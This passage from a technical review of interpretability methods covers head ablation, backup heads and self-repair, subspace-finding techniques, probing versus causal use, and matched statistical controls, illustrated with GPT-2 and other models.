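Zero and mean ablation can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose head A adds 5 to the logit difference on every prompt and another 1 on the prompts of interest, while head B adds nothing on average but 3 on the prompts of interest. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference on those prompts by 6 for A and 3 for B, while mean ablation lowers it by 1 for A and 3 for B. Zero ablation is the right way to test whether the model depends on a head at all. Mean or resample ablation is usually the better test of whether a head carries a behaviour,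 because that claim depends more on what the head does differently on the relevant prompts.

The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts the researcher averages a head's write over. If these are all harmful requests, the average contains any signal to refuse that they share, so mean ablation leaves that signal in place. Replacing the head's write with its average over harmless requests removes the signal.

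Park and colleagues had this difficulty with mathematical reasoning. Their pilot used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger reasoning model's answers, and problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Mean ablation of five "reasoning heads", which their attribution method had found only after this training, lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and mean ablation of five heads from the base model's circuit lowered it by about the same amount. They attributed the similar drops to the reference average, since prompts in open-ended reasoning vary in length, content and stage of the solution, and switched to zero ablation.

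Another, simpler explanation of the pilot is that both sets of heads matter about equally for these problems, and the zero-ablation results don't rule this out. On AMC, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score by 7.2 points and zeroing the base-model heads lowered it by 13.2, the reverse of what we would expect if the reasoning heads were especially important. On AIME 2024, a harder exam with 30 problems, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem, and zeroing the base-model heads changed nothing. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, zeroing either set raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3.

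Choosing an ablation value because it separates two sets of heads is risky, since the correct finding may be that the sets do not differ. Park and colleagues treat a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads, and leave resample ablation to future work.

They also tried halving heads instead of removing them. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without an explicit reasoning phase, and without it the model scored 30.0 on AIME 2024. Zeroing several heads specific to this non-reasoning mode raised the score to 36.6, but halving such heads lowered it to 20.0. If the heads simply held the model back, halving them should have helped a little. The differences amount to two and three problems, so they may be noise. Either way, an effect measured at a single ablation strength is weak evidence that a head belongs in H.

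### Backup heads and self-repair

An invented example shows how scoring heads one at a time can mislead. Heads A and B carry the same signal, which adds 4 to the logit difference if at least one of them is present. Head C independently adds 1.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 5 |

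Single-head ablation ranks C first and gives A and B a score of zero. A researcher who keeps only the top head would miss four fifths of the effect.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers in the Mary and John task, the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only about 5%. They repeated the path patching with the Name Movers removed and found eight other heads that helped take over the copying. They called these heads Backup Name Movers.

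Later work found such compensation, known as self-repair, well beyond this task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers and saw other layers compensate. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the effect does not depend on that kind of training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from prompt to prompt, sometimes more than offsetting the effect of the ablation.

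One can estimate the repair by subtracting the observed drop from the head's direct contribution to the output. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5, the rest of the model has repaired 1.5. That 1.5 may not have come from a backup head. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair, up to 30% of the direct effect, to the final normalisation, which can enlarge whatever remains after a deletion. A head that works against the behaviour can also contribute to the repair. If it lowers the score of whichever name earlier heads promote, it lowers that score less once those heads are removed.

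Only heads that carry the missing signal belong in H as backups. To find them, a researcher can ablate the heads already identified, score the remaining ones again, add any whose contribution has grown, and repeat until no new heads turn up. Restoring heads one at a time in a corrupted run also helps, because each backup is sufficient by itself. Restoration misses heads that work in series, so it should only supplement ablation.

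### Removing heads in pairs and larger sets

A more direct approach is to remove two heads at once and compare the drop with the sum of their single drops. A larger joint drop (a positive interaction) indicates that the heads back each other up, and a smaller one (a negative interaction) indicates that they work in series. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776, so researchers first draw up a shortlist.

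Rai and Ganguly measured all 15 pairs among the six heads that ranked highest in ablation in their jet classifier. The table gives seven of these pairs. The drops for single heads can be calculated from the sums that the preprint reports.

| Pair | Single drops | Sum | Drop together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L1H3 | 1.51, 1.50 | 3.01 | 2.57 | −0.44 |
| L0H1, L1H0 | 1.51, 0.74 | 2.25 | 1.94 | −0.31 |
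| L0H2, L1H3 | 0.73, 1.50 | 2.23 | 2.25 | +0.02 |
| L0H1, L0H2 | 1.51, 0.73 | 2.24 | 0.73 | −1.51 |
| L1H0, L1H3 | 0.74, 1.50 | 2.24 | 0.74 | −1.50 |
| L1H1, L1H3 | 0.64, 1.50 | 2.14 | 0.64 | −1.50 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.74, 0.64 | 1.38 | 0.64 | −0.74 |

Rai and Ganguly call a joint drop smaller than the sum of the individual drops "redundancy" and explain it by one head partly compensating for the other. But if one head backed up the other, the joint drop would be larger than the sum. This reference uses "series" for a joint drop smaller than the sum.

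Heads in different layers plausibly work in series. L0H1 is in the first layer, and later heads take its output as input. Removing L0H1 already spoils part of their output, so also removing one of them does less damage than it would in the intact model. Among the 11 pairs that span two layers, the interaction ranges from −0.44 to +0.02, so none looks like a pair of backups.

The results for the four pairs within a single layer are suspicious. In every pair, removing both heads did as much damage as removing only the weaker one, to within rounding. Removing both should do at least as much damage as removing the stronger one alone, even if the two heads work entirely in series. For L0H1 and L0H2, removing the second head would have to undo half the damage from removing the first. One such coincidence is possible, but four suggest that the code switched off only one head of each pair, a silent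 error similar to the misplaced GPT-2 ablation described earlier. It therefore remains unclear whether heads in the same layer compensate for each other's removal. Same-layer pairs were the most likely to do so, since the average outputs of L0H1 and L0H2 had a cosine of 0.92.

Removing heads in pairs is not always enough. If any one of three heads can produce the behaviour alone, removing two of them changes nothing, and the effect appears only when all three are removed. A complete test covers every combination, which takes 2ⁿ conditions for n heads, or 1,024 for a shortlist of ten and 65,536 for the 16 heads of the jet classifier.

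The usual compromise is to test a random sample of the possible sets of heads. Rai and Ganguly kept their six chosen heads, switched off the other ten, and measured the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. The six heads reached 0.953, against 0.979 for the whole model. The preprint reports this as 97.3% of full performance, but guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the six heads kept 94.5% of the model's improvement over guessing. They were also compared with 200 random sets of six heads, which were not matched to the chosen set in any way. The random sets averaged 0.869, and the chosen set beat all but eight of them. If that proportion holds for all 8,008 possible sets, about 320 would do at least as well as the chosen one.

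Adding heads to the set one at a time also showed that a head's contribution depends on which other heads are already in the set. L1H3 had a strongly negative recovery score, but adding it to four other heads raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, the largest gain from any head after the first.

Once a researcher has measured every combination, the Shapley value gives a fair summary of each head's contribution. It is the average extra drop from removing the head, taken over all possible removal orders. In the invented example, A and B each have a value of 2 and C has a value of 1, which add up to the full drop of 5. But two heads in series that are both necessary for an effect of 4 would also have values of 2 each. The Shapley value corrects the ranking but doesn't show how the heads work together, so researchers should also report the interactions.

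### Whether a head is the right unit

All these methods assume that the behaviour divides along the boundaries between heads. Nothing in the architecture guarantees this. Suppose that a variable occupies a subspace with projection P. In the notation used earlier for a head's reads and writes, the attention layer updates the variable at position i by

Σ_h P W_O^h Σ_j A_ij^h W_V^h x_j.

If the variable matters only through this update, only the sum of the heads' outputs has to be right. Two heads can produce an update of 1 as 1 + 0, 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.5 − 0.5. Zeroing the second head would then leave the update unchanged, halve it, or increase it by half, although the layer performs the same computation in all three cases.

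*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that how the heads divided the work depended on the statistics of the synthetic sequences, the number of heads and the course of training. It proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines where the heads attend with what they write into a given subspace. This measure can reveal the computation that theory predicts even when the attention patterns of individual heads look meaningless. In a joint claim, S can therefore have a clear role even in a model where no short list of heads does.

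There is some evidence of shared attention mechanisms in models trained on natural text. Bushnaq and colleagues cut attention to recent tokens in several heads at once by deleting a single query component, described earlier. One of those heads looks like a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token before, so a researcher could easily have attributed the behaviour to that head alone. Deleting any other query component had no distinguishable effect on this attention, and the deleted component was necessary on 96.7% of tokens.

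The same query component also helps heads attend to earlier punctuation and line breaks, with different heads covering different distances. Ablating one head would therefore remove parts of two behaviours and leave both partly intact. Most components have some weight in every head, but they span all heads of a layer by construction, so this is weak evidence by itself that the heads share the work. The deletion is better evidence. Some behaviours are concentrated in fewer heads. For example, a query component that helps to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are" has nearly all its weight in two heads.

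In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a sparse substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each learned feature in the substitute moves information using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features were harder to interpret. A single head is a special case of a mixture, so a well-trained substitute should do at least as well when mixtures are allowed. The evidence is therefore the size of the gap. The report describes its results as preliminary.

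Conversely, one head can do several unrelated jobs. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool for inspecting heads on a broad sample of text and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One head, which earlier work had studied because it helps measure line width, also links the two tokens of years such as 1776 and connects the pieces of long words in ordinary text. Another head was known for choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the text samples that activated it most strongly contained one. It seems to identify earlier content that the model is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's role on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on the full range of text.

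A set of heads chosen using refusal prompts will therefore probably have other functions, and removing whole heads disrupts all of them. Checking what the heads do on ordinary text before calling them refusal heads is an easy precaution.

Researchers still have good reasons to treat heads as units. Each head has its own softmax, which determines where it attends, and its contribution to the residual stream can be removed exactly. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, are easy to locate and can be understood individually. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some induction heads match by looser criteria (one connects "gleam" with the line break after the rhyming word "dream") but copy in the same way. The induction features that Jermyn and colleagues found also relied mainly on heads already known for induction.

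A head can still qualify if it does several jobs. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head can write its different results in different directions, so later layers can tell them apart without other heads.

Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention features exist only across several heads, but say they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when one views several together. The previous-token result does not quite qualify, because attention to recent tokens is visible in each head separately. Starting with whole heads is therefore reasonable, provided that one also tests sets of heads and parts of their output.

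A list of heads may also be specific to one training run. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared language models with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Heads in the middle layers were the least alike across runs, and in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer. The residual stream was comparatively stable, so a subspace may be easier to find again in a new run than a set of heads.

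Rai and Ganguly, by contrast, report nearly the same ranking of head numbers in five training runs of their jet classifier. This is surprising because heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so a given role could fall to a different head in each run. The runs may have started from the same weights. Anyone who retests a joint claim on a retrained model should select the heads again with the same procedure instead of reusing the old head numbers.

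## Finding the subspace and the heads that write to it

A researcher can score every head in a model but not every direction, because there are infinitely many directions. The search for S therefore has to start from the activations, the weights, or the effect of an intervention. This choice largely determines which subspace the search finds, and none of the three guarantees that the model uses that subspace.

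### Four ways to compute a subspace

The simplest method, difference in means, averages the residual stream at one layer and position over prompts that show the behaviour, does the same for prompts that do not, and subtracts:

d = x̄_yes − x̄_no, and r̂ = d / |d|.

Subtracting the average residual stream at a given layer on one set of prompts from the average on another gives a single direction d, such as the refusal direction. Since the stream is a sum of component outputs, d is the sum of the differences in each component's average output. These include a difference d_h for each head h up to that layer, plus the same differences for the embedding and the MLP layers. If r̂ is d scaled to unit length, the dot product r̂·d_h measures how much head h contributes to the direction, and over all components these dot products add up to |d|. If |d| is 10 and two heads contribute 4 and 3, those two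 heads account for 70% of the difference. Of the ways to find the heads that write to a subspace, this one takes the least computation. But d also contains every accidental difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful requests are longer than the harmless ones, part of d encodes length.

One can also start from a head and take the principal directions of its writes. For writes h₁, …, h_n on n prompts, with average h̄, the covariance matrix is

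C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ,

and S is the span of its k leading eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions along which the writes vary most. The share of the variance inside S is tr(PC)/tr(C), where P projects onto S and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. For a random subspace this share is k/d_model on average. A researcher who computes S from the writes of H can't then report the overlap between H and S as a discovery.

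A high-variance direction may serve no particular behaviour, or all of them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) deleted two-dimensional subspaces and measured the effect on the induction gain, which is how much lower the loss is on the second copy of a random block of tokens than on the first. Deleting two principal directions of the activations reduced the gain. In the GPT-2 models it also raised the loss on the first copy, where there is nothing to repeat yet, by 3.1 to 7.3 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms), so part of the effect was general damage. Deleting two dimensions chosen by the paper's own method changed that loss by at most 1.1 nats in the GPT-2 models, but by 2.8 to 4.0 nats in the Pythia models. Deleting random pairs of directions left both losses unchanged in these models. In GPT-Neo-125M, however, it removed 60–98% of the gain, so the test can't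 distinguish any subspace from a random one in that model.

The weights single out directions too. A head's value and output matrices act on the stream one after the other, and a singular value decomposition splits their product into simple parts:

W_O^h W_V^h = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part reads the direction vᵢ at the attended position and writes the direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such parts. S is the span of the uᵢ that matter for the behaviour. The decomposition is the same for every behaviour, so someone has to decide which uᵢ matter for this one.

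*Beyond Components* learns that choice. It gives each part a mask mᵢ between 0 and 1, feeds the masked-out share of most matrices with activations from a corrupted prompt, and adjusts the masks to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ,

where p and p_m are the output distributions of the original and the masked model. The first term keeps the two similar, and the second keeps few parts. In GPT-2 small, the masks kept about 9% of the parts for the Mary and John task, 5% for comparing years and 3% for choosing a pronoun. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70 on the names and from 0.77 to 0.75 on the pronouns. The paper reports minimal impact on performance for the year task as well, but the exact-match score there was only 0.33, against 0.77 and 0.86 for the other two. Masks can only rescale the singular vectors, so if the model uses a direction halfway between two of them, both have to stay. The paper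 lists this among its limitations.

Distributed alignment search drops that restriction and learns the directions themselves. Given a small causal model of the behaviour, it looks for k perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of U, whose subspace holds one of the causal model's variables. For each pair of a base and a source input, it makes an interchange intervention within that subspace:

x_new = x_base + UUᵀ(x_source − x_base).

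Gradient descent then adjusts U, with the model's weights frozen, until the output matches what the causal model predicts when the variable takes its value from the source. Because U is the first k columns of a learned orthogonal matrix, people often describe this as learning a rotation of the stream.

The four methods can give very different results, as a small example shows. Suppose a head writes (s, 2s, 3t), where s is 1 on prompts that show the behaviour and −1 on the others, and t is 1 or −1 independently of s. Suppose also that the head computes this from two perpendicular inputs, s and t, and that later layers read only the first coordinate.

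| Method | Direction returned |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 2, 0)/√5 |
| First principal direction | (0, 0, 1) |
| Singular vectors, strongest first | (0, 0, 1), then (1, 2, 0)/√5 |
| Distributed alignment search, k = 1 | (1, 0, 0) or (1, 2, 0)/√5 |

Only distributed alignment search can return the coordinate that later layers read, because it is the only method that uses the output. But it does not distinguish that coordinate from the direction (1, 2, 0)/√5. The first two coordinates always vary together, so swapping along either direction produces the right answer.

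In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, distributed alignment search did best at locating causal variables. Features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions) did no better than the residual stream's ordinary coordinates. The benchmark scores methods using the same kind of swaps that distributed alignment search trains on, so distributed alignment search has an advantage over methods trained without interventions.

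### Channels between heads

Singular vectors are particularly useful for checking whether one head writes to the subspace another reads from. An older measure is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues used on toy models. If M_A is the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices, and M_B is the matrix the later head uses to score positions, the score is ‖M_B M_A‖ / (‖M_B‖ ‖M_A‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Talking Heads* (2024) notes that the score's signal is extremely noisy in larger models.

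A calculation suggests why. Say matrix A writes to a 768-dimensional stream and matrix B reads from it, and both have rank 64 with all nonzero singular values equal to 1. If their subspaces are random, the squared norm of the product is about 64 × 64/768 = 5.33, and the score is 0.036. If one direction that A writes coincides exactly with one that B reads and the rest stay random, the squared norm rises to about 6.17 and the score to 0.039. A perfect one-dimensional channel raises the score by only 8%, an increase that ordinary variation between heads could easily hide.

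*Talking Heads* instead splits the matrices into their rank-one parts and compares those parts separately. In the calculation above, the shared direction would then give a cosine of 1 between a written and a read direction, compared with about 0.04 by chance. The paper applies this method to the inhibition heads of the Mary and John circuit, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. After finding the part through which two heads communicate, it searches for other heads that use the same part. This is close to what a joint claim needs, which is a subspace and a list of the heads that write to it and read from it.

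A match between weights shows only that the channel exists. The earlier head may rarely write along uᵢ on the prompts being studied, or the later head may attend to the same position for other reasons. *Talking Heads* therefore treats the channels as an interpretation until an intervention shows that they affect the later head.

### Directions that one can read but the model may not need

Another common way to find S is to train a linear probe, a linear map that predicts some variable from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that variable, but later computation may not depend on it.

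Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this in two-layer models with one head per layer, trained to continue sequences of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. The models did so at least 98% of the time even when the opening bracket was ten or more positions back. The researchers trained a probe for the distance between two tokens in the nesting tree. They then projected the directions the probe relied on out of the 64-dimensional residual stream and compared the result with that of projecting out random subspaces of the same rank.

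| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, probe directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing up to eight of the dimensions the probe uses to read distance hardly affects the model's accuracy. The random removals rule out one explanation, that accuracy is insensitive to any small removal.

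The conclusion that the model doesn't use distance is harder to defend. The probe's distances correlated with the true ones at only 0.35 on ordinary test sequences, so distance was not very readable even before any directions were removed. The case is stronger for nesting depth, where the probe reached 0.67 and removing its directions did not hurt performance in the harder versions of the task. For distance, removing the probe's directions hurts performance from 16 dimensions on. Sharma and colleagues argue that the sweep still rules out a use of distance spread over many dimensions, because random removals do more damage. But the performance loss at 16 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.447, larger than its average, so some runs probably collapsed while others were barely affected. The two kinds of removal are also matched only in rank, and a probe can pick directions along which the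 activations hardly vary, so that removing them deletes very little.

The effect also depends heavily on where one removes the directions. When Sharma and colleagues projected them out of the second layer's queries and keys, attention to the correct opening bracket fell by 0.778 at eight dimensions. They compare this drop with the small effects in the residual stream but not with the effect of removing random subspaces of the queries and keys, so it may partly reflect general damage. Still, these directions may well help determine where the head attends, even though little after that depends on them.

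The evidence about the head is much clearer. Blocking the single attention connection from a closing position to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967 in the harder versions, compared with 0.014 for a random connection. A joint claim about this model would therefore have a well-supported H but a doubtful S.

### The dormant-pathway dispute

Interventions don't necessarily avoid the problem with probes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that a patch along one direction can change the model's answer through a route that the model never uses on real inputs.

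Let v be a direction whose value varies with the input but which no later layer reads (a disconnected direction). Let w be a perpendicular direction that later layers do read, but whose value c is the same on every input (a dormant one). The base input has value b along v, and the source has value s:

x_base = b v + c w, and x_source = s v + c w.

Now patch along the direction halfway between them, u = (v + w)/√2. The two inputs differ by (s − b)v, whose component along u is (s − b)/√2, so

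x_new = x_base + ((s − b)/2)(v + w).

The patch moves the stream along w by (s − b)/2, although both inputs had the same value there. If b = −3, s = 3 and the logit difference is twice the value along w, the logit difference changes by 6. Patching v alone has no effect because no layer reads it, and patching w alone has no effect because both runs have the same value there. Copying the whole stream also has no effect. Only patching the mixture changes the logit difference, and it does so by producing an activation that neither input would produce.

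A method that trains a direction to have a large effect on the output will find u if v and w exist. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that such pairs are common in the hidden activations of MLP layers, and gives examples from the Mary and John task and from factual recall. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden dimensions and its output matrix maps them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected.

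Projection ablation has the same weakness. If b̄ is the average value along v, replacing the component along u with its average leaves c − (b − b̄)/2 along w, so the output starts to depend on b. A researcher would conclude that u carries the behaviour, even though mean-ablating v or w alone would have no effect.

Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the examples found in practice to how the critics had trained and evaluated their directions.

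The earlier example, in which a head writes (s, 2s, 3t), shows what they could have in mind. Patching along (1, 2, 0)/√5 from s = −1 to s = 1 gives the first two coordinates exactly the values that the head writes on the source prompt, and the model responds as it would to a real change in s. By the reasoning above, though, the patch looks like an illusion. Four fifths of the direction's squared length lies in the second coordinate, which no later layer reads, so 1.6 of the change of 2 in the first coordinate comes from the difference in the second.

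It therefore seems wrong to reject a direction just because part of it is disconnected. A patch is misleading when it creates activations that no input produces. In the same example, patching along (0.85, 0.53, 0) changes the first coordinate by 3.24, although copying the head's entire write changes it by only 2. Training that rewards the largest shift in the output would favor this direction. Two checks that take little compute would detect the problem. The first is whether patching along S has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, and the second is whether the patched values fall within the range of real runs. Both sides of the dispute could accept these checks without agreeing on what to call an illusion.

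### Removing a subspace from the heads that write it

None of these checks connects S to particular heads. Testing that connection requires removing S from the writes of H while leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

Adler and colleagues did this for a code for token position in GPT-2 small. The model starts with such a code because it adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Five heads in the second and third layers (L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7) write a new version of it. For each head, the researchers subtracted the head's average output for the current token's type and fitted the remainder as a linear function of the position vectors. The fit explained 61–67% of the variance.

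Three of these heads attend mainly to the token that marks the start of the text. That token's value vector is the same wherever the head reads it from, so it contains no information about the current position. The amount of attention on the token does change with position, and the position vector predicts it closely (R² from 0.91 to 0.996). Each head therefore writes a vector whose direction is nearly fixed and whose size depends on the current position in the text.

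The heads write position mostly outside the subspace the embedding uses for it. Ten dimensions hold 99.8% of the variance of the embedding's position code, but only 0.2–7.1% of the variance of the position code written by each of the four L1 heads, and 18.8% for L2H7. Chance would give 1.3%, so "separate" describes this better than "orthogonal". The heads' subspaces also overlap with one another to very different degrees, with an average squared cosine of 0.61 between L1H2 and L1H10 but 0.02 between L1H8 and L2H7.

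For the test, Adler and colleagues took the 20 principal directions of the fitted position writes, which account for 88% of the variance in the five heads' combined output. Projecting this subspace out of the five heads' writes raised the loss by 0.0117 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 1.2%. Removing the same subspace from L1 heads that do not write to it raised the loss by 0.0003 nats, and removing a random 20-dimensional subspace raised it by 0.0011 nats.

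The preprint highlights the ratio of 38 between the first figure and the second. This comparison is weaker than it looks because heads that hardly write to S lose almost nothing when S is removed from their writes, so a small effect was almost guaranteed. The comparison with the random subspace is more informative and gives a ratio of about 11. But a random 20-dimensional subspace holds only about 2.6% of a write on average, so removing it also deleted much less. A fairer comparison would match the amount deleted.

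Despite those reservations, this is the most direct evidence discussed so far that particular heads and a particular subspace are linked. It suggests that something these heads write into S helps the model predict text. The embedding's position code stayed in the stream throughout, so it evidently doesn't make up for removing what the heads write there. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers (0.028 nats), less for tokens that begin a word (0.016), and not at all for tokens that continue one. Attention patterns changed most in the next layer's heads.

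The experiment doesn't show how much of the heads' effect goes through S. That would require also removing the rest of their writes and comparing the results. The projection also deletes the heads' constant output within S, so part of the drop in performance could come from losing that constant rather than from losing information about position. This is also the case described earlier, in which H writes the signal into S, so H and S do not contribute separately.

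### When the whole stream works and its parts do not

A patching study, *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026, a single-author preprint), seems at first to point the other way. Mazaheri gave models a table that assigns symbols to four languages, a passage in one of them, and the question of which symbol matches the passage's language. A donor prompt had a passage in another language and its own table. Mazaheri copied activations at the end of the question from the donor into the original prompt and counted how often the model then chose the symbol that the original table gives for the donor's language. To give this answer, the model has to take the language from the donor and look it up in the original table. The effect is the rate of this answer minus the average rate of the other wrong answers.

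| Model | Activations copied | Effect (95% interval) | Original answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B-it | Whole stream, layer 37 | 0.170 (0.103 to 0.237) | 76% |
| gemma-4-31B-it | Attention output, layer 37 | 0.020 (−0.007 to 0.050) | 96% |
| gemma-4-31B-it | MLP output, layer 37 | 0.020 (−0.003 to 0.050) | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Whole stream, layer 42 | 0.425 (0.283 to 0.567) | 45% |
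| Qwen3.6-27B | All 14 attention and MLP outputs, layers 36–42 | 0.025 (−0.017 to 0.083) | 95% |

Each of these comparisons uses one assignment of donors to prompts. Repeating the whole-stream patch in gemma with two other assignments gave 0.107 and 0.140.

The stream result shows that the activations at these positions contain enough to change the answer, but not which directions do so or which components wrote them. The results for single outputs show that no one layer's attention or MLP output is enough. This is not very surprising, since each patch replaced only one term of the sum that makes up the stream at layer 37.

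The Qwen result is harder to explain. Copying the whole stream up to layer 33 had no effect, and neither did copying all 14 outputs from layers 36 to 42, yet copying the stream at layer 42, which contains both, had a large effect. This resembles the pattern in which restoring both parts works but restoring either alone does not. Later layers may need the early and late contributions to agree. Alternatively, layers after 33 may attend to the original passage, which is still in place, and overwrite the donor's language with that passage's. Mazaheri favours the second explanation for the failure of early patches but did not hide the passage after an early patch, which would decide the question. Copying the 14 outputs may also fail because together they form an activation that doesn't fit the stream they are added to.

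It is unclear how to interpret the largest effects. In gemma-4-31B-it, copying the stream three layers later raised the effect to between 0.55 and 0.65, while the model gave the original answer only 9–15% of the time. Mazaheri takes this to mean that the donor's late computation simply replaced the original one. But the model would also stop giving the original answer if the patch transferred the language perfectly. The donor's answer is also usually a different symbol from the one Mazaheri counted (in the Qwen runs they coincided in 8 of 60 pairs). The effect of 0.17 may therefore understate what the stream can transfer.

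This study also gives the clearest evidence that a change in what can be read from the stream is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Mazaheri used a Jacobian lens, which replaces the later layers by their average linear effect and lists the words that an activation would then favour. At layer 39 of the Qwen model, copying the whole stream, the attention output, or the output of a single head moved the donor's language up the list by almost the same amount (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 on a logarithmic scale). The three copies changed the answer to the predicted one in 29, 1 and 0 of 80 pairs, respectively. A researcher using only the lens could have credited the single head with the entire effect.

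The lens does supply a usable candidate for S. For each language, Mazaheri took the direction in the stream that most raises the language's name in the lens. This defines S by what later layers read, as recommended above. Projecting the donor language's direction out of the copied stream at layer 39 lowered the rate of the predicted answer by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on how donors were assigned. Removing a random direction, scaled to remove the same amount of activation, changed the rate by about one point at most. The language directions have an average cosine of 0.50, so removing one also removes much of the others, but the effect persisted after Mazaheri made the direction orthogonal to the other 19. At least half of the patch's effect survived the projection, so this direction carries only part of the behaviour in this task, and nobody has identified the directions that carry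 the rest.

The two studies are compatible, because Adler and colleagues tested necessity by deleting part of what some heads write, while Mazaheri tested sufficiency by inserting it, and a contribution can be necessary without being sufficient. Mazaheri describes the attention output in the Qwen model as necessary but not sufficient, though the evidence that it is necessary is weak. When the task was only to identify the passage's language, replacing the whole stream at layer 39 with its average lowered accuracy by 60 points, while replacing only the attention output lowered it by 2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Other layers may compensate for the missing output, as backup heads do, but showing this would require removing the output from several layers at once.

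## Controls and statistical tests

Removing almost any part of a model does some damage. A drop in the behaviour therefore supports a claim about particular heads only if the code removed those heads, the metric had room to change, and removing other heads would have done less damage. In the preprint *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang checked these conditions for GPT-2 small, and each check changed what one could conclude.

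### An audit of GPT-2 small

In the copying task, the model read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to continue with the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. She did this twice, once with a correctly placed hook (a piece of code that changes an activation while the model runs) and once with the faulty one described earlier, which acts after W_O has mixed the heads. She had found the faulty hook in existing code. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads.

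GPT-2 small copied the right word in 99.5% of 200 sequences and solved none of 200 simple additions. Because accuracy was at or near its limit on both tasks, Huang used log-probability to choose and test heads.

She chose the five highest-scoring heads on one half of the copying sequences and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, taking its typical probability from about 0.44 to about 0.29. The average drop was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 nats for 1,000 random sets from the same layers. No random set reached 0.412 (p = 0.001 for both comparisons).

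Comparing the top five heads with heads picked at random is a weaker test than it looks, because the top five of any reproducible ranking will beat random picks. The ranking was almost the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the comparison shows that it was not noise but gives little evidence about what the heads do. The figures are also averages over removals of one head at a time. Huang did not remove the five heads together, so her results cannot show whether they compensate for one another.

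To test whether the damage was specific to copying, Huang subtracted the damage that the same removals did on the addition problems. Only 0.139 nats remained, so removing the five heads also did about 0.27 nats of damage on a task unrelated to copying. Nearly 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, it was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Addition is an awkward comparison because the model cannot add, so a lower probability for an answer it never gives hardly shows that it lost an ability.

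Another reason to doubt that the GPT-2 heads specialise in copying is that four of them are in the first two layers. The five known induction heads must come after the fifth layer, because *The Communication Map of a Transformer* finds from the weights that a fifth-layer head writes most strongly into the keys of all five. The four early heads probably supply something that many tasks need.

### What a control can match

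A matched control repeats the intervention on random heads or directions that share some property with the ones named in the claim. Matching on each property rules out one rival explanation.

| Control on | Property matched | Rival explanation excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Number | Removing that many heads anywhere does this much damage |
| Heads | Layer | Those layers are fragile, whichever heads one removes |
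| Heads | Length of the write | The named heads simply write large vectors |
| Heads | Attention mass on the relevant tokens | Any heads that attend to those tokens would do |
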